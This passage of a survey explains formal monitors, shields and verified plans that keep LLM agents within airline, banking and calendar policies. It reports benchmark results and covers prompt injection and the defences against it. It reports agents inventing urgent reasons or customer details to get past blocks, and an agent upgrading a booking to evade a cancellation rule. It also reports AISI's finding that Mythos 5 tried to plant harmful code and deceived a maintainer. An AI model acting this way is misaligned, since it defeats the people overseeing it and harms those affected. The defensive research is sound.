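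A third formula requires that a booking eventually succeed. This would be a liveness property if runs could go on forever, but here each run ends when the agent calls `done`. MENTOR can therefore block `done` until a booking has succeeded, which turns the requirement into a safety rule about order. The agent could still repeat useless calls and never finish, so MENTOR also gives it advice.

MENTOR converts the formulas into a game graph to decide what to block and what to advise. The agent chooses a call, the environment determines the result, and each position records what the manual still requires. MENTOR marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a requirement or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it brings an unfinished duty closer to completion. At the start of the Toronto–Chicago task, both kinds of booking and `done` are unsafe, while checking the distance is progressing.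 Booking a flight becomes progressing after the check returns 700 km, and `done` becomes progressing after a booking is confirmed. The agent may still make safe calls that make no progress, but MENTOR reminds it of its unfinished duties.

The graph covers which tool the agent calls but not every value it supplies. A separate solver handles rules about values, such as this one for business class:

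```
class = business  →  business_allowed(x,y)
```

If the traveller asks for business class without giving an urgent reason, the solver rejects the call and looks for values that satisfy the rules. MENTOR then suggests the same booking in economy. In the experiments, agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason after a business-class booking was rejected. MENTOR blocks this by requiring the reason to come from the user's request.

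MENTOR can deliver its decisions as text alongside the tool's results, which Anand and colleagues call a prompt shield. If the operator has access to the model's next-token probabilities, a token shield can also act while the model is writing a tool call. It sets the probability of some unsafe continuations to zero and raises the probability of those that make progress. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because values that are acceptable separately may be unsafe together.

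Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on three benchmarks covering eight domains. Their main measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all five of five attempts. Here are the results for two inexpensive proprietary models on the four domains of the MANTRA benchmark, without a shield and with the prompt shield:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
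| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so some of the smaller gains may be noise. The gains were larger on AgentOrca, the second benchmark. Qwen3, a small open-weight model, rose from 37% to 80% on banking tasks and from 23% to 92% on healthcare tasks. Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76% on banking and from 0% to 85% on healthcare. On MANTRA, Llama 3.1 sometimes did not follow the written advice and repeated blocked calls, and the token shield helped it more than the advice did.

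Advice seems to account for much of MENTOR's advantage over other monitors. On one task, AgentSpec's rules correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 of the runs the agent then booked nothing. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row because it had misread the manual. However, AgentSpec's rules outperformed MENTOR on the operations tasks with the stronger open-weight model Qwen3.6, reaching 77% compared with MENTOR's 70%.

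The third benchmark, SOP-Bench, had a faulty scorer that ignored the values in tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, 68% of the runs scored as successful for Qwen3 without a shield had registered a patient with details that didn't match the agent's own lookups. None of the runs scored as successful with the prompt shield had this fault. Anand and colleagues left the benchmark out of their main results.

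An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by giving up safely. But MENTOR doesn't guarantee compliance with the manual, partly because the translation may be wrong. To test a translation, a second language model writes sample traces and labels them as compliant or not, an ordinary program compares the labels with the formulas' results, and a third model settles disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a translation can pass this test and still miss requirements. Task completion also depends heavily on the translator. When they replaced Claude Opus 5 with Qwen3.8 as the translator, the share of operations tasks that a shielded Qwen3 agent completed in all three attempts fell from 64% to 34%.

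The shield relies on another language model at run time to turn the user's request and any free-text results into facts the formulas can use. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, a shielded Qwen3 agent completed 80% of tasks in all of three attempts when GPT-4.1 extracted the facts, but only 2% when Qwen3.6 did. With a small model trained for this job, the figure was 68%. The shield applies the formulas exactly in every case, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those facts.

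MENTOR also stops blocking `done` after a set number of calls (25 on MANTRA), so an agent can eventually end its run with duties unfinished. It checks only tool calls, not text, so an airline agent behind such a shield could promise a customer a refund that the manual forbids.

### Verifying the network itself

Schneider notes that a program needs no monitor if someone can prove in advance that it will never break the rule. For a neural network, the proof must show that no input in some range leads to a forbidden output. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two modes, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of modes, and a verifier has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

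In 2017, researchers proved properties of networks of about this size that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Verifiers have since handled much larger networks, mostly on narrow questions such as whether slight changes to one image could change how the network classifies it. The language models that run agents are larger still, with billions of adjustable numbers, and proofs about all their possible behaviour are still far beyond current methods.

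Besides the model's size, another obstacle to proving that a language model never cancels a partly flown trip is that the proof would need a precise definition of which conversations concern such a trip. The monitor needs only the answer from `check_flown`. A proof about a network also covers only one version of it, whereas a shield remains valid after retraining. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the shield's guarantee for the network and shield together, since the network alone may still choose forbidden actions.

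### Where the rules come from

A monitor enforces only the rules it has, so someone has to work out what could go wrong. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method used for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. Analysts first list everyone the agent affects and what each of them values. From each value they identify a possible loss, then look for behaviour that could cause it. For losses that matter enough, they write requirements and turn these into rules a machine can check.

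The paper's example is a calendar agent that resolves clashes and emails the people involved. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. Nobody has attacked it, and each tool has worked as intended. The analysis would start from the user's interest in privacy and lead to a rule that an email must not contain private data about anyone but its recipient. The colleagues' interest in timely news leads to a second rule, that the agent must email every participant immediately after changing an event.

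The same method could lead the airline to a rule that the agent may cancel only the logged-in customer's reservations, because the list of people affected includes other customers who want to keep their bookings.

Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks the calendar agent from sending any email after it has listed the user's events. This policy has the same form as Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, and it keeps event details out of emails. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so it could never send the notice of the change that the second rule requires. More permissive options include hiding unrelated events from the model and asking the user before sending anything private.

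Doshi and colleagues checked their design with Alloy, a tool that examines every run of a model up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found private data leaking into an email when the rules were absent, and it found no violation once they were added. The check does not cover longer runs, and it assumes that all data is correctly labeled, for example as "private". They have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

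A monitor that sees only one run at a time cannot enforce some requirements exactly. Suppose the airline's agent must not reveal whether a particular person is on a flight. If it answers "I can't discuss that" only when the person is on board, the refusal reveals that they are. Detecting this leak requires comparing the reply with what the agent would have said if the person were not on board. The monitor cannot make that comparison, so it can prevent the leak only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as requiring the same reply to every question about passengers.

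These rules also cannot make the planner choose well. If a logged-in customer asks "What happens if I cancel R8?", the agent could check R8, cancel it and promptly refund the right card. Every monitor for the airline's rules would allow this. Preventing it would require judging what the customer meant or having the customer confirm before the cancellation.

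## Checking machine-generated plans before they run

A runtime monitor checks an agent's calls one at a time, so it may block the fifth step of a task after the first four have changed something. The language model could instead write its whole plan before acting, in a language simple enough for a program to analyse. A checker can then reject a bad plan before it changes the customer's reservation. This review is similar to the one a library plan gets, but a program does it in seconds, for a plan that may serve only one customer.

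A plan has to stay fixed once it has passed the check, because the check is of little use if text the agent reads while running the plan can change the remaining steps.

### CaMeL: a planner that never reads untrusted text

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps the plan fixed by separating planning from reading. It builds on a design by the programmer Simon Willison that uses two language models. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, CaMeL has three main parts:

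- The planner is a language model that receives the user's request and writes the plan as a program in restricted Python.
- The reader is a second language model, with no tools, that takes a piece of untrusted text and returns a value in a fixed form, such as an email address.
- The interpreter is an ordinary program that runs the plan, makes the tool calls and stores the results where the planner never sees them.

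If a customer told the airline's agent to cancel and refund "the booking in the email I forwarded", the planner might write this:

```
mail = get_forwarded_email()
R = reader(mail, "Which reservation is this about?", ReservationNumber)
if check_flown(R) == "not flown":
    cancel(R)
    refund(R)
```

The planner finishes this program before anything opens the email, so a malicious instruction in the email cannot add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that every run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can still affect which of the plan's existing branches a run takes.

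The email could also make the reader return the wrong reservation number, so CaMeL tags every value with where it came from and who may see it. The number in `R` still counts as coming from the email after the reader extracts it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. One such function stops a banking agent from changing a password unless the new password came from the user. The airline could use a policy that refuses to cancel a reservation if its number came only from an email.

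AgentDojo, a common test of such defences, has 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, with malicious instructions planted in the data the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise earlier results as showing that CaMeL is much more secure than filtering tools or marking untrusted text, at a comparatively modest cost in completed tasks. The cost was much higher when Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, reran the test on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small:

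| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 |
| Tasks completed when nobody attacks | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Tokens (pieces of text) processed per run | 28,000 | 94,000 |

One very small model accounted for 17 of the 20 successful attacks. Small models also explain much of the drop in completed tasks, because they often failed to write a runnable program, with the worst failing in 68% of runs. Within the Gemma 4 family, the failure rate fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest, so the average of 24.9% probably understates what CaMeL can do with a strong planner.

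Better planning would not solve all of CaMeL's problems. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks but blocked at least 17 harmless ones. Some users want an agent to act on information from a source that the policy marks as untrusted, such as an emailed bill. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), a rival defence, CaMeL also ran significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

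Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, in which the agent's own model writes the security policy. Its policies let 676 attacks through, across 14 of the 15 models. The results differ from CaMeL's because CaMeL's model writes only a program, which runs under a fixed policy. A faulty program usually just leaves the user's task unfinished, but a faulty policy makes the enforcer allow the attack. An airline that accepts generated plans should therefore still have people write, or at least approve, the rules that the plans must satisfy.

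CaMeL's guarantee also does not automatically extend to a group of agents. One agent may put text from an untrusted source into a request to another agent, which then treats the whole request as its user's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on three agents that each had control-flow integrity, although the group as a whole did not. Their remedy is to send trusted instructions and untrusted values separately, so that the second planner never reads the values. Across their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Separating the channels reduced the number of tasks completed, though by less with stronger models.

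### CaMeLoT: checking every path through a plan

CaMeL checks each call against its policies as it happens. If a plan breaks a rule in its last step, the agent will already have carried out all the earlier steps. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues released in September 2026, adds a check between planning and execution.

An ordinary program translates the plan into a finite set of states, with transitions for every way the plan could continue. It labels the states with facts such as which tools the agent has called so far and whether a tool's arguments come from trusted sources. The model checker nuXmv then checks every path against rules written in computation tree logic (CTL). In CTL, A means "on every path", G means "at every point" and F means "eventually".

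The sample program that looks up Bob's email address in a channel's messages and then writes to Bob becomes five states: a start, three calls and an end. Under one possible rule, direct messages may go only to trusted recipients:

```
AG ( call_send_direct_message  →  recipient_trusted )
```

The reader extracted the address from messages that anyone in the channel could have written, so the address is untrusted and the rule fails at the third call. nuXmv returns a counterexample, a path that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT turns this path into written feedback, and the planner revises the plan until a version passes or the planner runs out of attempts. A revised plan might instead use an address the user supplied.

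Because the whole plan is available, CaMeLoT can also check liveness properties, which a monitor that only blocks actions cannot enforce. The airline could require that every path containing a cancellation also contains a later refund:

```
AG ( call_cancel  →  AF call_refund )
```

This establishes that the plan attempts a refund, but the bank could still reject it.

To test such rules, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven for an agent that handles security alerts, along with seven plans that each broke one. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen the rules to fall outside what CaMeL can check, so the result confirms that CaMeLoT works as designed but doesn't show how often such violations occur in practice. On AgentDojo, CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tool calls that change something. Most of the other six depended on facts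 available only at runtime, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL's own checks stay on while the plan runs.

The translation into states leaves out the conditions on branches and loops. After each pass through a loop, the model may either repeat it or leave, whatever the real program would do. This keeps the number of states finite, but it adds paths that can never happen. A plan for cancelling two bookings shows the problem:

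```
all_unflown = True
for R in ["R8", "R9"]:
    if check_flown(R) == "flown":
        all_unflown = False
if all_unflown:
    cancel("R8")
    cancel("R9")
```

The real loop always runs twice, so both checks come before either cancellation. But if the model allows the loop to be skipped, it contains a path with no checks, and CaMeLoT would reject a safe plan. Nikolaou and colleagues accept these false alarms because they often require only another attempt at planning, which is a much smaller problem than carrying out part of a bad plan.

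The simplification can also make CaMeLoT too lenient, because CaMeLoT records that the agent has called a tool but not the values involved. If a rule said only that a check must come before any cancellation, a plan could satisfy it by checking R8 and then cancelling R9, or by cancelling R8 after the check had returned "flown". To enforce the airline's actual rule, CaMeLoT would need a runtime check that compares reservation numbers and examines the results of earlier checks.

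A plan that does nothing breaks no safety rule, so CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the user's request. A language model fills in fixed templates, such as "this tool only after that one", and ordinary code converts them into CTL. For 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the tools needed to make the required changes. For the other 12, a checker relying on the model's output might have rejected a correct plan or accepted an incomplete one.

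### SPA: plans that reuse earlier results

If an agent remembers earlier requests, an attack in one request can affect a later one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker put a false account number in the invoice, Tuesday's payment goes to that account, even though the plan contains exactly the steps the user wanted.

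SPA, from August 2026, stores each result with one label for secrecy and one for trustworthiness. A later planner receives a description of the stored result, such as "details of the Acme invoice", but not its contents. The planner writes one complete plan per request, using only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask a reader to interpret text, show something to the user, branch, and loop.

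A checker then follows the labels through the plan. A value computed from several others becomes as secret as the most secret of them and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy. With simple ranked levels, a value may go into a tool only if

```
secrecy(value)  ≤  highest secrecy the tool may receive
trust(value)    ≥  lowest trust the tool accepts
```

The false account number keeps its low-trust label overnight, so a payment tool that requires trusted inputs cannot receive it on Tuesday. Steps inside a branch also inherit the labels of the branch's condition. If a customer asks the airline to cancel a trip "if the hotel's email says it is closed", an untrusted email determines whether the cancellation happens. SPA would reject that plan if `cancel` required trusted inputs, but CaMeL's control-flow integrity permits it.

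Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano. Without the label check, 0.4% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded and the agent completed 53.0% of tasks when nobody attacked. With the check, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0%. On a version of the test that spread each task over several requests, the check reduced successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2% and completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%.

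Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from fixing the plan early, and on these results the label check seems to bring too little benefit for its drawbacks. But the planted attacks were mainly meant to give the agent new instructions, which the planner never read. They were a weak test of attacks like the false account number, which a fixed plan does not stop. A fairer comparison would need attacks that corrupt values and take effect in later requests.

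SPA also gives the planner only one attempt, because Girrens and Wang want to prevent it from revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. Extra attempts do no harm if the rules are complete and the checker is sound, because no unsafe plan can pass. But if the rules have a gap, a planner that keeps revising is more likely to produce an unsafe plan that passes. With only one attempt, though, any mistake, even a misplaced variable, ends the request.

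### Soteria: a library of checked parts

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) combines generated plans with something close to a plan library. It was tested partly on the airline policy from *τ²-Bench*. One of its formal rules is almost the same as the airline's rule about checks. Others concern data, such as the rule that a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. Each tool also has a contract, with a precondition its inputs must satisfy and a postcondition its result will satisfy.

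The planner writes a guarded transition system, which is a set of states joined by transitions. A transition can call a tool, and it may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can take it. This simplified plan is one that He and colleagues use to illustrate a mistake:

```
LOOKUP:   r = look_up(R)                   →  AGE
AGE:      hours = hours_since_booking(r)   →  RULES
RULES:    if hours ≤ 24                    →  CANCEL
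          otherwise                        →  REFUSED (end)
CANCEL:   cancel(R)                        →  DONE (end)
```

Before a plan runs, Soteria translates it into logical claims about three of its properties and passes the claims to Dafny's proof checker.

For tool contracts, Dafny must prove that the guard and the facts established by the time of each call imply the tool's precondition. For progress, it must prove that every state is reachable and that the plan cannot get stuck. The two guards at RULES pass because they cover every possible number of hours. If the planner had written `hours < 24` and `hours > 24`, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have left the agent with no permitted step.

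For the policy rules, the translation adds a numbered log of the calls made along each path. At every end state, each cancellation in the log must come after a check of the same reservation that returned the right answer. The path through CANCEL contains a cancellation and no checks, so the proof fails. Soteria reports the failed rule to the planner, which can add the missing step. Unlike CaMeLoT, Soteria keeps values and guards in its analysis, so it can distinguish a check of R8 from a check of R9. It avoids the difficulty with loops by rejecting any plan whose transitions lead back to an earlier state.

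Longer plans can use sub-plans, which are procedures that Soteria has already verified, each with its own contract. The cancellation contract guarantees that the reservation will be cancelled, or left unchanged if the policy forbids cancelling. A short parent plan can handle a customer's request for a cancellation and refund by calling the sub-plans for each in order. The checker relies on their contracts and does not examine their steps again. Unlike a traditional library, this one was written with help from language models, but people could still read and correct it.

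In Soteria's default mode, the agent may depart from a verified plan. The agent, a language model, receives the plan as a list of remaining steps, which shrinks as results arrive. If the planner cannot produce a fully verified plan within its limit of attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. A runtime monitor therefore enforces the contracts and rules on every call. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look at the plan for another way forward.

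### What the tests and the ablation show

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. They compared it with an agent that only had the policy in its instructions, an agent with a language model judging each call, and two rule-based monitors, including AgentSpec. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table gives the success rate of the best alternative, followed by Soteria's:

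| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

With Soteria, no task with any of the four models contained a violation. The other systems avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks on any benchmark. Soteria's perfect score is less surprising because its monitor enforced the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. The score shows that the monitor worked, but the success rates are better evidence of whether the agents remained useful.

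On the shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without Soteria often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. In one case, it made 11 calls to look up the user, the order and the products but did not make the exchange. With a plan that specified the final step, it completed the exchange.

Soteria was much less successful on Toolathlon, where it prevented rule violations but completed between 9.3% and 18.6% of tasks. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of these tasks but broke rules in more than half of the ones it completed.

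He and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that shows what each component contributes, by adding the components one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 violations, 44% success | 27 violations, 32% success |
| Plan with verification | 10 violations, 46% success | 24 violations, 32% success |
| Verification and sub-plans | 12 violations, 50% success | 22 violations, 38% success |
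| Verification, sub-plans and monitor | 0 violations, 60% success | 0 violations, 62% success |

Sub-plans made verification much easier. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the planner could use the sub-plan library, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself. The library also cut the typical plan from 11 states to 8. The agents still broke rules 12 and 22 times until He and colleagues added the monitor.

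The most likely explanation is that the agents didn't follow their plans. With verification and sub-plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4 mini broke at least one rule in 10 of the 50 tasks. In the separate comparison, only about three of its plans failed verification. If the same was true here, the agent had a verified plan in most of those 10 tasks but didn't follow it. A proof about a plan covers only runs that follow the plan, just as an AJPF proof covers only the interpreter that was checked.

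In Soteria's default mode, the guarantee therefore comes from the monitor, while the verified plan mainly helps the agent finish the task within the rules. The ablation doesn't measure how much the plan helps, because no version had the monitor without a verified plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which had success rates of 50% and 36% with the same two models but didn't prevent every violation. Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is also uncertain for GPT-5.4 mini. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

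Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the guarantee would come from the plan. Only fully verified plans may run, and the agent may make only the calls that the plan allows at that point, so no separate rule monitor is needed. The generated plan then works much like a library plan written for a single request. If a customer asks the agent to cancel R8 and look up R9, the strict mode blocks the harmless lookup unless the plan includes it, while the default mode allows it.

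The ablation also supports letting the planner retry. With sub-plans, 48.5% of plans passed on the first attempt and 95.6% passed within eight retries. Under SPA's single-attempt rule, about half of these requests would have ended before the agent acted.

### Weak points in the rules, the checks and the blocking

All of these systems depend on someone turning a policy into correct formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified this translation as the main bottleneck. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained for the job reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better, but the kind of error matters as much as the rate.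 A checker can detect an invalid formula, but if the formula is valid and has the wrong meaning, the resulting proof shows only that the plan satisfies the wrong rule.

People can make these mistakes too. For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules, and He and colleagues then spent a few hours on each benchmark comparing the drafts with the written policy, clause by clause. When they later audited the results, they still found missing and wrongly encoded rules, which they corrected. The 100% figure therefore refers to rules that improved during the study. An airline that deployed the first version would have enforced the mistakes until someone noticed them in the records.

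An example from He and colleagues shows how a rule can fail to serve its purpose. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation that wasn't eligible. The agent, running without Soteria, upgraded it to business class, which made it eligible, and then cancelled it without checking whether any flights had been flown. The researchers describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit, and note that Soteria would have required the missing check. But their formal rule on eligibility accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed as business class. If the agent looked the reservation up again after the upgrade, that rule alone would not stop the cancellation.

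Checks before execution are also limited in scale. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handled about 5 to 30 actions, and that most advance checks needed someone to specify a finite workflow beforehand. CaMeLoT and Soteria relax the second limit because the plan can be written minutes before it runs. In a conversation, though, each new message can make the plan out of date, so Soteria writes and verifies a new one at every turn. With GPT-5.4 mini, this raised the average cost of an airline task from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents. That is cheap compared with a wrong refund, but the approach could be impractical for a task with hundreds of steps.

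An agent may still fail to find a good action after a monitor blocks a bad one. In a study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents serving simulated customers, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often invented customer details to get past the identity check. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as very low because it comes from a single study of two small open-weight models. Soteria's agents had a checked plan to return to after each block, and with Gemini 3 Flash they completed as many airline tasks with the monitor as without it.

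## What fixed procedures gain in reliability and cost in flexibility

Soteria's success rates suggest that a good plan can help an agent both obey the rules and finish its task. A human-written procedure could do the same for work people already know how to do, but for other work there may be no known procedure to write down.

### Planning trips with the rules in code

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. An expert writes the whole procedure as a program, or "blueprint". The program calls a language model for limited jobs, such as choosing a restaurant, but the model never decides which step comes next.

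They tested the design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents search a database of transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions and write an itinerary. Each plan must satisfy hard constraints, which the user states (such as a budget), and commonsense constraints, which the user doesn't state. One commonsense constraint forbids eating at the same restaurant twice. The blueprint enforces it roughly like this:

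```
used = nothing
for each meal:
    options = restaurants in today's city, except those in used
    r = the model's choice from options
    add r to used
```

The model cannot choose a repeat because the program has already removed it from the options.

With Claude Sonnet 4, the blueprint produced a fully acceptable plan for 35.56% of tasks. The best alternative with the same model, ATLAS, did so for 18.00%. ATLAS is a Google system in which several agents search, plan and check each other's work. Qiu and colleagues also report that the blueprint broke commonsense constraints 11 times, compared with 275 for ATLAS.

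The count of 11 commonsense violations is hard to believe. A reported 45.56% of the blueprint's plans broke at least one commonsense constraint, which would mean at least 455 violations on the reported 1,000 test tasks. The 35.56% pass rate fits the benchmark's 180-task validation set better, since it equals 64 out of 180. The count also leaves out hard constraints, which the blueprint broke 336 times and ATLAS 265 times. With both kinds included, the blueprint had 347 violations and ATLAS had 540, a reduction of about a third.

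The blueprint also had an advantage because its code included the benchmark's scoring rules. To measure this advantage, Qiu and colleagues gave the other agents these rules in written instructions and ran 100 tasks. ATLAS scored 24.5 and the blueprint 37.2. They describe these scores as the average share of constraints satisfied, but on that measure their main results would give about 64 and 71. The scores look more like pass rates. If they are, knowing the rules raised ATLAS from 18.0 to 24.5, which closed about a third of its gap with the blueprint, and the other two thirds came from the blueprint's design. This estimate is rough because the two ATLAS scores come from different sets of tasks.

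The gap also varied with the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blueprint passed 40% of tasks and ATLAS 35%.

Other systems have since done much better on TravelPlanner. An early GPT-4 Turbo agent passed only 0.6% of tasks, according to *TREK* (2026). In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model by rewarding it for each constraint its plans satisfied. The model, which chose every step itself, passed 0.1% of the test tasks before training and 62.8% afterwards. A learned planner can therefore beat a hand-written blueprint even on a task with known rules.

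The training still required people to write those rules in a form a program could score. It also gave no guarantee, since 12.6% of the trained model's plans broke a commonsense constraint. The reward that produced the best travel planner lowered the model's average score on unrelated question-answering tests from 41.9% to 36.7%.

General-purpose models can break even simple rules. In the case studies in *Planner-R1* (2025), some of GPT-5's travel plans repeated a restaurant or did not return the traveller home. Smaller models trained for the task avoided these mistakes in the cases shown.

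The highest scores come from designs that combine written structure with a model's choices. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits each request into transport, accommodation, dining and attractions. Each part is handled by a behaviour tree, which sets the order of steps and what to do when one fails, and calls a language model for suggestions. A coordinator checks shared limits such as the budget and sends failed combinations back for another attempt. This system passed 91.67% of the validation tasks. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the same tasks for a pipeline that retrieves facts, drafts a plan and revises it up to eight times.

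These studies used different models, so their scores don't show which design is best. None tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might need less help from written structure.

### Requesting a rule and enforcing it

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, give a general argument for putting the order of steps in code. Suppose an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A short loop will process every page exactly once. A language model that chooses each step for itself might fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. Instructions in the prompt can't rule out these errors, because each choice is still a sample from a probability distribution.

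Small error rates also compound over many steps. An agent that picks the right next step 99% of the time, independently at each step, gets through 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time. At 99.9%, this rises to about 95%. Qi and colleagues conclude that a better model makes failures rarer but cannot rule them out.

This calculation assumes that an agent can't recover from an error, but an agent that fetches a page twice can notice the mistake and continue. Code can also guarantee that the agent writes eight summaries, but not that they are accurate.

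The argument supports enforcing rules in code, but a runtime monitor can do that without fixing the whole path. A written loop also makes required steps happen. A monitor that only blocks actions cannot make an agent fetch the eighth page, although it can, like MENTOR, prevent the agent from finishing without it.

Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen. Their agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 86.8% on three categories of task with at most 15 steps per task. The same model scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps when it controlled the loop itself. The 72.1% figure comes from a public leaderboard, so the two agents may have differed in other ways too.

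### Two blueprints in production

Qiu and colleagues also report on two blueprints in everyday use. One diagnoses servers that run out of memory. To find the cause, it copies the server's memory. Copying briefly freezes the server, so the blueprint does it only after the server has stopped receiving users' traffic. Before the team added this check, about six incidents a quarter involved copying the memory of a server still in use, and afterwards none did.

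The other blueprint sorts crashes in an Android app with tens of millions of daily users. The share of false reports fell from about 30% to 8%. One reason is that the blueprint stops if it cannot match a crash to the app's source code, instead of letting the model guess which team is responsible.

| | Server memory | Android crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a draft report before | About 30 minutes | About 4 hours |
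| Time to a draft report after | About 5 minutes | About 8 minutes |

These are before-and-after figures from working systems, not controlled experiments. Much of the time saved probably comes from replacing manual work, which an open planner could also do. The check on servers in use covers a single action, so a monitor could enforce it on any planner.

The fixed order of steps did not make the model reliable without such checks. When Qiu and colleagues removed one check from each of two blueprints, the model reported a nonexistent memory leak based on an empty file in one case and named a source file that didn't exist as the cause of the problem in the other.

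### Work that has no written procedure

Blueprints help less when the agent has to discover something. Qiu and colleagues' blueprint agent solved 56.7% of 30 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, compared with 43.3% for a ReAct agent using the same model. But both agents failed on several kinds of task, including growing plants and working out how traits are inherited, because no fixed procedure could cover what the agent would need to find out. Qi and colleagues also accept that exploratory work may suit agents that choose their own steps.

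Agents trained to make their own plans can carry skills over to tasks that nobody wrote a procedure for. Wu and colleagues gave their travel planners a tool for searching Wikipedia and asked them general-knowledge questions, which their training hadn't covered. A blueprint for planning trips would have no steps for answering such questions. The largest model averaged 18.1% before training on travel tasks, and 42.9% after training with a less detailed reward than the one used for the best travel planner.

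These tests score only the final answer. In other tasks, the agent's actions along the way can matter more than the result. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) later investigated, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer.

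The attempt did no real-world harm, but nobody had asked the agents to make it. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

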